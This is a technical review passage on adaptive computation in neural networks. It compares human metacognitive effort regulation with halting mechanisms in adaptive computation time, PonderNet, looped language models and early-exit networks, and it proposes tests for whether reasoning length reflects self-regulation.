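# Adaptive computation and reasoning length: do AI systems regulate their own effort?

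## Effort regulation in people and how to test for it in a machine

Adaptive computation is any method that lets a neural network use different amounts of computation on different inputs. Some networks learn when to stop computing, some answer early once they reach a set confidence level, and some language models write longer reasoning before some answers than before others. The amount of computation often rises with the difficulty of the problem. People also work longer on hard problems, and psychologists have studied for decades how they decide whether to continue. Effort regulation means adjusting how much work goes into a task based on one's own progress, the chance of success, and the time and effort required. A machine whose computation rises with difficulty may or may not be regulating its effort, because several different mechanisms produce the same rise.

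A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs through its layers once for every token it writes, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of computation. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning before its answer, and its reasoning length is the number of tokens in that reasoning. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and training changes the weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely.

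This section uses two statistical ideas, correlation and calibration. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how consistently two quantities rise together (positive) or move in opposite directions (negative). It doesn't show whether either one causes the other. Calibration is the match between confidence and success. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 70% sure is right about 70% of the time. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, distinguish calibration from resolution, the ability to tell the items one will get right from those one will get wrong. People tend to be overconfident on average but still moderately good at judging which items they are more likely to get right. That is enough to decide which of two problems deserves more work, but knowing when to stop working on either one also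 requires calibration.

### Monitoring and control

The standard account of how people regulate mental effort comes from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990). They divide thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a simplified model of how that work is going. Monitoring carries information up from the object level and updates the model. Through control, the meta-level starts, continues, changes or ends activity at the object level. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it, and they stress that control by itself yields no information about the object level.

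Before a student starts learning foreign vocabulary at her own pace, she decides how well she must learn each word to remember it at the exam. Nelson and Narens call this target the norm of study. She also forms a first impression of which words will be hard. She then studies a word for a while and judges how likely she is to recall it later. She moves on if that judgment reaches her target. Otherwise, she gives the word more time, perhaps with a different memory trick, and judges again.

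This loop can operate even when the judgment is poor. Thomas Nelson and R. Jacob Leonesio (1988) told students to keep studying each item until they were sure of recalling it, but the students later recalled only 49% of the items. They may well have been regulating their effort using inaccurate judgments of their own learning. A machine with poor confidence estimates could regulate its effort badly in the same way.

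A system could also have a good estimate and not use it. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, looked for such gaps in twenty language models by asking each model, after every answer, whether to keep the answer or withdraw it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was on average 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In a separate task, the models could answer outright, ask for a hint or decline, and Sonnet answered outright 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as showing that Sonnet monitors its answers but doesn't regulate its choices in advance. But a hint halved the credit, and Sonnet scored about 0.91 out of 1 on the task, so answering outright was the better choice on nearly every item. When the payoffs favour one choice throughout, a sensible policy can easily look like a lack of control, so the result is weak evidence of a gap.

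### How people spend effort on hard items

People usually spend more time on hard material. Lisa Son and Janet Metcalfe (2000) reviewed 46 published experimental conditions, and learners preferred the harder items in 35 of them, according to a summary by Koriat and colleagues. In the vocabulary example, the extra time looks like sensible compensation, since the hard words start further from the target.

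The compensation mostly fails. Nelson and Leonesio found that learners who aimed for accuracy spent up to ten seconds more per item than learners who aimed for speed, chiefly on the difficult items, but remembered hardly any more. They named this the labour-in-vain effect. Undorf and Ackerman (2017) found much the same with word pairs in *The puzzle of study time allocation for the most challenging items*. A group with unlimited time, instructions to master everything and cash prizes for the best scores studied each pair for 7.55 seconds, compared with 4.78 seconds in a standard group. Recall was 74% and 71% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Extra effort sometimes helps, though. In another of their experiments, pairs were worth either five points or one. Learners spent about 0.85 seconds longer on the valuable pairs and recalled 67% of them, a reliable gain over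 the 61% they recalled of the rest.

Learners seem to know when extra study time fails to make up for an item's difficulty. In an unpublished 1983 study that Koriat and colleagues describe, one group set its own study times while another saw every item for the same fixed time, matched to the first group's average. If self-pacing made up for difficulty, the correlation between an item's rated ease and its later recall should have been weaker in the self-paced group, but it was 0.82 there and 0.76 in the fixed-time group. In a second experiment, self-paced learners predicted their own recall and correctly expected to do worse on the items they had studied longest.

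Koriat and colleagues propose that learners spend much of the extra time because the task requires it. They study an item for as long as it needs, without planning to compensate for its difficulty, and infer from the time spent that the item is hard. The estimate of difficulty then results from the effort, whereas in the vocabulary example it causes the effort. Effort that a person chooses to invest, because an item matters more or carries a larger reward, instead raises confidence. Both patterns appear in one experiment. Learners study high-reward items longer and feel surer of them, but among items with the same reward, they feel least sure of the ones they study longest.

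The distinction also shapes how people interpret their own effort. Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman (2014), in *Judgments of Learning Depend on How Learners Interpret Study Effort*, had 42 students learn 60 word pairs. After each pair, half the students rated how much effort it had required, and half rated how much they had chosen to invest. Study times hardly differed between the groups. In the "required" group, students expected to recall less when they had studied a pair for longer (a correlation of −0.27), while the "chosen" group showed almost no correlation (−0.02). Van Kessel, Ashburner and Risko (2023), in *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, asked 182 people both questions after a statistics lecture. With the other rating held constant, people who reported more required effort expected lower test scores, and people who reported more chosen effort expected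 higher ones. Measuring effort in seconds mixes the two kinds, and measuring it in tokens may too.

People are also less confident in their slow answers than in their quick ones, whereas a student who stopped at a fixed level of confidence, as in the vocabulary example, would be about equally confident in both. *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* (Ackerman, 2013) explains this with a diminishing criterion, meaning that people settle for less confidence as time passes. In the study, 44 students worked on puzzles such as PINE, CRAB and SAUCE, where one word (here APPLE) combines with all three, and rated their confidence every 15 seconds. Their confidence in the current solution generally rose as they worked. Students who could also answer "don't know" kept working on moderately quick problems when their early confidence was 33 out of 100, but on their slowest problems they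 submitted answers with an average final confidence of 33.

Ackerman's model adds a time limit, beyond which people stop however confident they are. Undorf and Ackerman found support for such a limit in word learning. Study time levelled off for the items that people thought they were least likely to remember, whereas it would have dropped if they had quickly abandoned them. In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) proposed that when people may decline to answer, they also give up if their confidence falls below a minimum that stays constant over time. In her first experiment, students' confidence in the answers they submitted fell with time (a correlation of −0.37), while their confidence in the answers they withheld averaged 30% and showed no reliable trend. Each student withheld only three or four answers, so the individual trends are noisy, but the average trend was also flat in two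 further groups of participants.

### When one more step is worth its cost

None of this fixes how much effort would be right. Decision theorists have a standard for that, the value of computation, which Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, summarise as the expected improvement in the quality of a decision minus the cost of deliberating. For a single further step it can take this form:

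$$\mathrm{VOC}(c \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, c\right] - V(s) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here *s* is the state of the work so far and *c* is one more step, such as another line of reasoning. *V(s)* is the expected value of the best answer available if work stopped now. The step leads to a new state *s′*, whose value nobody knows in advance, so 𝔼 averages over the possible outcomes. The cost is the time, money or anything else the step uses up. The rule is to continue while VOC is above zero.

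Suppose a correct answer is worth one point and a reasoner has a 60% chance of being right. Another 100 tokens would raise that chance to 64% on average, with a penalty of 0.01 points for using them. The net value is 0.64 − 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.03 points, so the reasoner should continue. Once the chance reaches 80% and the next 100 tokens would add only half a percentage point, the net value is −0.005 points, so it should stop. It should also stop on a problem where the chance is stuck at 5%. By this standard, a reasoner should work longest on the problems where more work helps, which aren't necessarily the hardest. A step that gains nothing by itself can make a later step useful, so a careful reasoner evaluates whole sequences of steps.

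People don't always regulate their effort rationally, as the labour-in-vain effect shows. A machine's resemblance to people and its rationality should therefore be judged separately, since it could have either one without the other.

Developers can also build the standard into training. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), whose method Oh and Gobet describe, trained language models with a reward of this form:

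$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is the correct answer and *z* is the written reasoning. π is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, so the first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the probability of the right answer. The last term subtracts γ for each of the *l(z)* tokens. The trained models wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones. But this reward acts during training, while the value of computation describes a decision made while working on a problem. A model could earn a high reward by learning which kinds of problem benefit from long reasoning, without ever checking how a particular attempt is going.

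### Four explanations of the same correlation

A model that writes more tokens on harder problems may be regulating its effort. That would mean it estimates its own chance of success, and this estimate determines whether it continues.

The model may instead have acquired a learned input–length mapping, a rule that sets how long it reasons based on the kind of input, without checking how the work is going. Such a model writes 3,000 tokens on anything that resembles an olympiad problem because similar problems were paired with reasoning of that length in training.

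A stopping rule imposed from outside can also produce the correlation. For example, an engineer may write a program that halts the network as soon as its confidence passes 90%. The network produces the confidence value, but the program uses it to determine when to stop.

Finally, harder problems may just have longer solutions. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes more lines than multiplying two two-digit numbers, regardless of how the writer feels about the task.

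Most of these explanations can be true together. Longer solutions are compatible with all the others. A developer can cap tokens whether the model regulates its effort or follows a learned mapping. A model could also start with a length typical for the kind of problem and then extend or shorten it as the attempt unfolds, as an experienced examinee does. The mapping and regulation exclude each other only as explanations of the same stretch of extra tokens, because the system either used an estimate of its chances of success there or did not.

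Monitoring is hardest to distinguish from a mapping between problem category and reasoning length before the work begins. Nelson and Narens count a learner's first impression of difficulty as monitoring, although the learner infers it largely from how the item looks. A model's advance estimate of difficulty should also count as monitoring if it tracks the model's own chance of success and the reasoning length depends on it. If the length depends only on the problem's category, the process is a mapping.

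The predictions differ in this invented example. Problem A is to add forty four-digit numbers, which people find hard but the model does correctly 95% of the time. Problem B is a small picture puzzle that most people solve at a glance but the model solves only 40% of the time.

| Explanation | More tokens on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation by the model's own estimate | B | More work can add at most 5 points of success on A, but up to 60 on B |
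| Mapping learned from human solutions | A | People write more on problems they find hard |
| Mapping learned from reward on the model's own attempts | Probably B | Longer reasoning paid off on similar puzzles in training |
| Outside rule with the same token budget for every problem | Neither | The budget ignores the problem |
| Outside rule that stops at a confidence threshold | B | Confidence takes longer to reach the threshold |
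| Longer solutions | A | Forty numbers take many additions |

The prediction for regulation assumes that the model's estimate of its chance of solving B is roughly correct and that more work on B appears useful. A model with a mistaken estimate of 95% has no reason to work longer on B, and it should stop early if B appears hopeless. The threshold rule also requires confidence that tracks actual success.

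If the model spends more effort on A, it is less likely to be regulating that effort by an accurate estimate, once the experimenter has accounted for the forty additions. If it spends more on B, the result rules out a mapping copied from human solutions, but not a mapping learned from reward or a threshold set by an engineer. The experimenter can easily check for a threshold by reading the code that runs the model, but needs further experiments to distinguish regulation from a mapping learned from reward.

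### Tests that separate them

The example suggests a general first test, which is to separate human difficulty from model difficulty. Human difficulty can be measured by people's error rates or solution times, and model difficulty by how often the model fails over many attempts at the same problem. The two go together in most collections of problems, so a match between token counts and human solution times does not show which of them the model follows. The test therefore needs problems that are hard for people but easy for the model, or the reverse, preferably with solutions of similar length.

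Problems unlike the training data can help test whether a model regulates its effort or has only learned which reasoning length goes with which kind of input. If length depends on the kind of input, the model should give the wrong length to an easy problem in an unfamiliar format, or to a hard one that looks like a familiar easy one. If the model regulates its effort, length should still follow its actual chance of success. A failure is harder to interpret than a pass, because the model's estimate of that chance may also be less accurate on unfamiliar material. Nelson and Leonesio's students were told to study each item until they were sure of it, and then recalled 49%. They too may have estimated poorly, but that would not show that they were following a table of study times.

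Researchers can directly test whether a model's internal estimate of success affects how long it reasons only by changing that estimate. The cause could also run the other way. Koriat's work shows that low confidence can result from long effort, and a model too might become less confident because its reasoning has run long. Researchers can train a probe, a simple predictor that reads the expected chance of success from the model's activations, and then use steering, which adds a chosen direction to those activations, to raise or lower the estimate while the problem stays the same. If the model uses the estimate to regulate its effort, the length of its reasoning should change. The added direction might affect length without changing any estimate, so a good experiment checks that steering also changes the model's stated confidence, and that random directions of equal strength have no such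 effect.

Changing the stakes or the time available is the oldest test in the human literature. People give more time to items worth more points. In a third experiment by Undorf and Ackerman, a tight overall limit cut study time from 3.67 to 1.82 seconds per item. Koriat and colleagues note that under severe time pressure people even reverse their usual preference and favour easier items, which makes sense when hard items are no longer worth the time they take. For a machine, the experimenter can state a price per token or a penalty for errors. A system that regulates its effort should cut the steps that gain least, whereas a system following a learned mapping that ignores prices should not change its behaviour. Effort settings, the controls by which users ask for more or less reasoning, are poor evidence of regulation because a developer can train a model to write less whenever the setting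 is "low", which is another learned mapping. An unfamiliar price, stated in words, is a better test.

The remaining test compares attempts at the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, gives the reason for it. Two systems can both register difficulty, spending more on harder problems, and still differ in effort allocation, which is how they distribute continued work among attempts at one problem. One may give up on failing attempts while the other pursues them at length, and both would show the same correlation across problems. The comparison within problems takes a form like this:

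$$\log t_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + \gamma_{\text{problem}} + \varepsilon_i$$

For each attempt *i*, *t* is its duration in seconds or tokens, and *c* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The constant α sets the baseline, γ accounts for whatever makes a particular problem long or short for everyone, and ε is the remaining variation. β is positive if successful attempts ran longer than failed ones at the same problem, and negative if they ran shorter. Because the input is the same each time, a mapping from input to length cannot by itself explain why duration is related to outcome. The sign of β does not identify the cause, since a failed attempt may run long because the model detected a mistake and tried to fix it, or because a wrong approach happened to take more steps.

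## Adaptive computation time and PonderNet: networks that learn when to stop

Some networks contain a stopping rule that training adjusts along with the rest of their weights. They are a good first case because the rule is a short formula that is easy to inspect. A reasoning model has no separate stopping rule. It ends its reasoning by generating a particular token, in the same way it generates every other token.

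*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the design that most later work builds on. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each item to the next. Normally it updates the state once per item, no matter how hard the item is. Adaptive computation time lets the network update its state several times before moving to the next item.

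### How adaptive computation time works

Each update takes in the previous state and the same input again, along with a marker for whether this is the first look at that input. After update *n* the network produces a provisional output *yₙ*. An extra unit, the halting unit, also turns the current state into a number *hₙ* between 0 and 1. The network adds up these halting values and stops at the first step *N* where the total reaches 0.99. (With a threshold of exactly 1, it could never stop after a single step.)

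The final output is a weighted average of the provisional ones. Each step before the last has its halting value as its weight, and the last step gets the remainder *R*, which is whatever is left of 1:

$$R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n \qquad\qquad y = \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n\, y_n + R\, y_N$$

The network averages its states in the same way and carries the result on to the next item.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the network stops at step 3. The first two outputs get weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and the third gets the remainder, 0.2. If those outputs put the chance that the answer is "odd" at 20%, 60% and 90%, the network's final figure is 54%, well below the 90% from its last step. Graves expected training to shift nearly all the weight onto a single step, after which the averaging would hardly matter.

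Without a price on steps, such a network tends to go on computing for as long as it can. Graves therefore defined a ponder cost, *N* + *R*, which is 3.2 in the example, and added it to the ordinary training loss *L*:

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau \sum_{t} (N_t + R_t)$$

Here *t* runs over the items in the sequence, and τ sets how heavily each step is penalized. *N* changes only in whole steps, so training can't reduce it gradually and reduces the remainder instead. If the second halting value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the remainder shrinks to 0.1 and the sum of *N* and the remainder falls to 3.1. If it rises to 0.69, the total of the halting values reaches the threshold after two steps, and the network doesn't take a third. The developer has to choose τ by hand, and the results depend heavily on it.

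### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the repeated updates but gave the halting value a different meaning. It is now the probability λₙ of stopping at step *n*, given that the network has got that far. The overall probability of stopping at step *n* is then

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

With the same three values, the network stops after step 1 with probability 0.3. It reaches step 2 with probability 0.7 and stops there half the time, which gives 0.35. It stops after step 3 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14, leaving 0.21 for later steps.

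| Step | Halting value | Weight in adaptive computation time | Chance of stopping in PonderNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Later | – | 0 | 0.21 |

In use, PonderNet makes a random draw after each step and answers with the output of the step at which it stops. Nothing gets averaged. The training loss is

$$L = \sum_{n} p_n\, \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}_n) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_G(\lambda_p)\big)$$

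The first term scores the output ŷₙ of every step against the correct answer *y* and weights each score by the chance of stopping at that step. The KL term measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior, a distribution over steps that the developer picks in advance, and β sets how much that distance counts. The prior has a constant chance λₚ of stopping at each step, so it averages 1/λₚ steps. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) had already used a prior of this shape for image networks.

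The prior replaces the explicit penalty τ, and Banino and colleagues found it much easier to set. With λₚ at 0.1, which favours ten steps, their network still used only about three for the task below. Of the values they tried, only 0.9, which favours roughly one step, prevented the network from solving the task.

### Where the extra steps go

Researchers tested both methods on the parity task, in which the network must say whether a list contains an odd number of ones. Graves gave the network 64 numbers at once, with between 1 and 64 of them set to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0. Without adaptive steps, the error rate was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or below, the mean error fell under 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of nonzero numbers.

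Banino and colleagues made the test harder by lengthening the list to 96 numbers, training on lists with 1 to 48 nonzero elements, and testing on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet went from about three steps to five and stayed almost perfectly accurate, while adaptive computation time fell to chance. PonderNet can't have memorised step counts for the test lists, because it never trained on lists with that many nonzero elements. But computing parity piece by piece takes more work when more elements are nonzero, so longer solutions would also produce this rise in steps.

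The same is true of Graves's addition task, where the networks that used the fewest steps took about one extra step per digit, as a child adding on paper would. The pattern was less clear in his logic task, where the network had to apply a chain of one to ten logical operations. Some networks took more than ten steps for a single operation, the easiest input, but from five operations upwards the number of steps rose with difficulty as expected. Graves suspects that the networks learned one method for short chains and another for long ones. When the penalty per step is small, training also does little to remove unnecessary steps on easy inputs.

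Graves trained networks with adaptive computation time to predict the next character of Wikipedia pages. The adaptive steps hardly improved the predictions, but the networks used more of them at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. The difficulty of predicting the next character does not seem to explain the extra steps at full stops, since a space nearly always comes next. Graves proposes that the extra computation prepares for the coming word or sentence.

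One of the passages contained two ID numbers, whose digits the network couldn't have predicted however many steps it took. Its uncertainty and errors were high there, but it didn't take more steps, so the halting unit wasn't simply responding to uncertainty. In this respect the network did better than the students who spent extra time on hard items without benefit. But this is one passage and one network, and a learned rule that assigns few steps to digits inside an ID tag would have produced the same result.

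### What the halting unit learns

The gradient of the loss tells how training pushes each halting value up or down. For any step *n* before the last, Graves derives

$$\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial h_n} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,(y_n - y_N) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,(s_n - s_N) - \tau$$

where *s* is the state. Raising *hₙ* moves weight from the last step to step *n*. The first term is the harm this does to the current prediction, and the middle term is the harm it does to later predictions by way of the state. The price τ is what it saves. If the last step's output and state are no better than those of step *n*, only −τ remains, so training raises *hₙ* and the network stops sooner. If the later steps improved matters by more than the price, training lowers *hₙ* and the network runs longer. The middle term also explains why a pause at a full stop can pay off when the next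 character is easy.

This is the comparison behind the value of computation, the gain from further work minus a penalty for the computation it uses. But it is made during training, when the correct answer is available and the later steps have already been run. After training, the halting unit has neither, and it computes a number from the current state using fixed weights. Training never requires it to predict the network's error, and a halting value of 0.3 is a weight in an average, not a 30% chance of being right or wrong. The formula also contains nothing about step *N* + 1, which the network never took.

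A variant that Graves abandoned shows that halting values can serve the training objective very well without indicating anything about how the computation is going. It penalized the average number of steps under the stopping probabilities instead of the number actually run. The network learned to set the first halting value just below the threshold and the following ones to zero, so the average number of steps was low even though the network kept running. The later outputs grew so large that they dominated the average output despite their tiny weights.

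PonderNet comes closer to the value of computation. Differentiating the first term of its loss gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda_n} \sum_k p_k \mathcal{L}_k = S_{n-1}\left(\mathcal{L}_n - \bar{\mathcal{L}}_{>n}\right)$$

where *Sₙ₋₁* is the probability that the network is still running when it reaches step *n*, and the barred term is the average loss over the later stopping points. Training therefore raises the chance of stopping wherever the loss now is lower than the loss to expect from going on. This covers steps beyond the one where the network would usually stop, because PonderNet computes a loss for all of them. What comes out at the end is still only a chance of stopping.

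The halting unit is therefore a learned mapping from states to stopping. Training rewarded it for behaving as if it estimated the value of computation, though it makes no such estimate. It is harder to tell whether the unit ignores how the work is going, as a learned input–length mapping does. The unit receives a new state after every update, so it could respond to progress, such as whether the network has combined all the parts of a parity problem. It could equally well count down from a number set at the first step. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by damaging the partial result midway and checking whether the unit allows extra steps, as it should if it responds to progress, or stops on schedule.

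### Against a fixed number of steps

The obvious alternative to an adaptive network is one with no halting unit, which makes the same number of updates on every input. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto, 2018) tested such networks on Graves's parity and addition tasks, counting a task as solved at 98% accuracy. On parity, a network with two fixed updates per input solved the task in 22,000 training steps, while the quickest adaptive network needed 53,000 and averaged 1.81 updates. On addition, a network with five fixed updates needed 514,000 training steps, compared with 899,000 for an adaptive network that averaged 5.08 updates. Three fixed updates were also enough for addition, though training took longer.

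On these tasks, then, most of the benefit of adaptive computation time came from repeating the update rather than from varying the number of repeats. The fixed number must also be chosen by hand, since two updates failed on addition. Fojo and colleagues tested only problems of the sizes used in training, whereas PonderNet's advantage appeared on larger ones. Banino and colleagues compared PonderNet with adaptive computation time on those larger problems, but a network fixed at five steps might have done as well.

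The result was similar in image recognition, at a larger scale. Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016), in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, applied Graves's method to a 101-layer network, letting it skip the later layers in each of its four blocks. For each of four values of the computation penalty τ, they also trained a fixed network that used about as much computation on average as the adaptive one. The fixed network was more accurate at three of the values, by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, and the adaptive network was more accurate at the fourth, by 0.08 points.

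Adaptive computation worked better when the amount could vary within an image. In a second version, each region had its own halting value, so the network could use less computation on empty sky than on a dog. In an object detection system, this version scored 29.0 with 72% of the full network's computation, compared with 29.2 for the full network. The maps of where it used its computation also somewhat resembled where people look. Combined with a simple bias towards the centre of the picture, they predicted human eye fixations with a score of 84.7%, compared with 83.4% for the centre bias alone. This gain is small and concerns where people look rather than how long they persist.

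### Looped language models

The Universal Transformer, which Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018, applied Graves's adaptive computation time to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It runs the same layer repeatedly and uses Graves's method to set the number of repeats. Banino and colleagues replaced that method with their own, PonderNet, and compared the two on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories. Both versions solved all 20, the Universal Transformer in 10,161 steps and PonderNet in 1,658. One learned stopping rule can evidently use far more steps than another to solve the same tasks, although the comparison doesn't include a network with fixed depth.

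*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to full-sized language models. Its Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and run each token through the same stack of layers up to four times. After each loop, an exit gate gives a probability of stopping. These probabilities combine as in PonderNet, and the token exits once their running total passes a threshold that the user sets. Training uses a prior that favours all four exits equally. Without it, training would push every token to the fourth loop, because the loops that tokens use most also improve most.

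Zhu and colleagues then froze the language model and trained the gate alone on measured gains. For each token they computed *I*, the amount by which the latest loop had reduced the prediction loss, and set the gate's target probability of continuing to

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here the gate does learn to predict something about the value of a step, which neither Graves's halting unit nor PonderNet's had to do. The target looks backwards, however, with the gain from the loop just finished standing in for the gain from the next. It is also lopsided. A loop that gains nothing still yields a target of 0.44, so the gate never gets a firm signal to stop.

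The extra training helped a little. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it raised the gate's accuracy from about 64% to about 66% at an average of 2.5 loops. Using two loops for every question gave 60.4% and using three gave 66.7%, so choosing randomly between two and three for each question would give about 63.6%. The original gate was therefore barely better than chance at picking the questions that needed a third loop. A simple rule that involved no learning, stopping when the state had almost stopped changing, came within one or two points of the gate with extra training.

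### Whether depth follows difficulty

In practice, Ouro's depth hardly varies. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) recorded where tokens exit in the released models. Almost none exited after the first loop. Most exited after the second or third, depending on the threshold, and neighbouring tokens usually exited at the same depth. In the versions trained for reasoning, with a threshold of 0.3, essentially all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated tokens exited after the second loop. They conclude that Ouro behaves much like a model with a fixed, lower depth, regardless of how difficult the token is.

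They trace this to the prior, which applies to every token separately. If four tokens each exit with certainty at a different loop, the exits are spread evenly across the group, which matches the prior. But each token's own distribution is as uneven as possible, so each incurs the maximum penalty, log 4 or about 1.39. A gate that confidently sorts tokens by difficulty is therefore penalized most. Mishra and colleagues instead applied the penalty to the average distribution over a batch of tokens, which reduces it to zero in this example. They trained models of 160 million weights from scratch with each version. With the new penalty, exits spread over all four loops and often differed by two or more loops between neighbouring tokens.

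In the samples they inspected, the tokens that exited early were easy ones such as commas and spaces. Graves's networks, by contrast, spent more computation on those same characters. The two findings may not conflict, because a comma is easy to predict while the word after it often isn't. Whether a token counts as difficult depends on whether one means predicting the token itself or predicting what follows it.

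Arithmetic gives a cleaner measure of difficulty. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small looped networks to evaluate nested expressions of up to ten operations, modulo 23, in at most six loops. They withheld each expression's length, so the network had to infer it. The learned gates assigned later exits to expressions with more operations. As with parity, though, more operations also mean a longer solution.

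### Whether the halting improves performance

Those gates followed difficulty, but networks without them reached the same accuracy in fewer loops. Popescu and colleagues also trained networks with no gate, giving each loop a fixed share of the training loss, and then used a simple measure of confidence to decide when to stop. The best ungated network reached 95% accuracy at an average of 1.4 loops and 99% at about 1.6. The best networks with learned gates needed 2.8 loops to reach 95%, and none of them reached 99%.

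The problem was more the gate's effect on training than its decisions about when to stop. A learned gate also determines how much training each loop receives, which affects the answers available at each depth. Popescu and colleagues froze the better network and fitted a new gate to it, and the gate worked well. Fitting a new gate to a network that had been trained with one brought no improvement.

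They then compared Ouro's own gate with the best simple rule on six tests for each of the two models. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Many of the differences are tiny and come from single runs, so the fair reading is a draw. Even a draw is a poor result for a gate trained specifically to decide when to stop.

Ouro's gate does better against a fixed depth. The released code ran all four loops even for tokens that had exited, because later tokens look back at earlier ones at every depth. Mishra and colleagues let later tokens use the deepest result available, so that exiting early saved computation. With this change, the larger reasoning model averaged 58.5% on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, at 2.3 loops per token. It scored 48.9% when fixed at two loops and 61.8% at three. Running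 a minority of tokens deeper thus recovered most of the benefit of a third loop. Sending an equal share of randomly chosen tokens deeper would show how much of that gain comes from the gate's choices.

*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found that adaptive exits also beat fixed depth at every average depth on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This held for Ouro and for Huginn, another looped model, which stopped when its computation had converged. The paper also describes a gate that predicts Ouro's exit one loop ahead, and it closely matched the original gate's exits and accuracy. The information that determines when a token exits is therefore largely present before the last loop runs.

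The small models that Mishra and colleagues trained with the batch-wide penalty give the most favourable result for learned halting. At first, early exits hurt their predictions, because later tokens had to use results from fewer loops than in training. After training that included early exits, the models predicted text better when their gates controlled the number of loops than when they ran all four loops on every token. That training may have made the later loops less useful, so a separately trained network of fixed depth would be a fairer comparison.

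## Early-exit networks: stopping when confidence passes a threshold

The simple confidence rule that did better than learned gates in small looped networks comes from an older design, the early-exit network. This kind of network runs each layer at most once and has extra classifiers attached to some intermediate layers. Each classifier produces a provisional answer and a confidence score. If the score passes a threshold, the network gives that answer and skips the remaining layers. Unlike adaptive computation time, the basic design has no unit that learns when to stop.

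### How an exit works

Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, added one or two side branches to each of three existing image classifiers. They trained all the exits together on a weighted sum of their losses, so the early layers learned features that could already support an answer. Each exit computes a probability for every class, and the entropy of those probabilities measures its confidence:

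$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. Low entropy therefore means high confidence, so the network stops when entropy falls below the threshold. Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

Suppose a network classifies an input as cat, dog or fox, and stops when the entropy of its prediction falls below 0.5 nats. The first exit gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is about 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes, so the network continues. The second exit gives 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. The entropy is now about 0.39, so the network answers "cat" and stops.

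On a set of handwritten digits, 94% of the images left at the first exit. The network ran 5.4 times as fast as the original on an ordinary processor, with practically the same accuracy (99.25% compared with 99.20%). On small colour photographs, only 41% of the images left the largest network at the first exit, and 45% went through every layer. That network ran 1.9 times as fast as the original, but its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%. *BranchyNet* is now a historical system. Many later networks use the probability of the top class instead of the entropy, and recent work has changed how designers set the threshold and what they train the score to predict.

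Early exit is the only design in which the amount of computation depends, by construction, on the network's own confidence. A program compares the confidence score with the threshold at each exit, so changing the score can change where the network stops.

The designer sets the threshold and decides how to weigh accuracy against computation, and the network computes a score for each input. Teerapittayanon and colleagues tried many thresholds, plotted accuracy against running time, and picked a point where the network was much faster and about as accurate as before. That choice implies a tradeoff between accuracy and running time, which *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) makes explicit with a fixed penalty for every layer. On the same photographs, the chosen threshold for the first exit was 0.0001 in one *BranchyNet* network and 0.3 in another, so an entropy value that counts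 as confident in one network may not in another.

### Confidence without reliability

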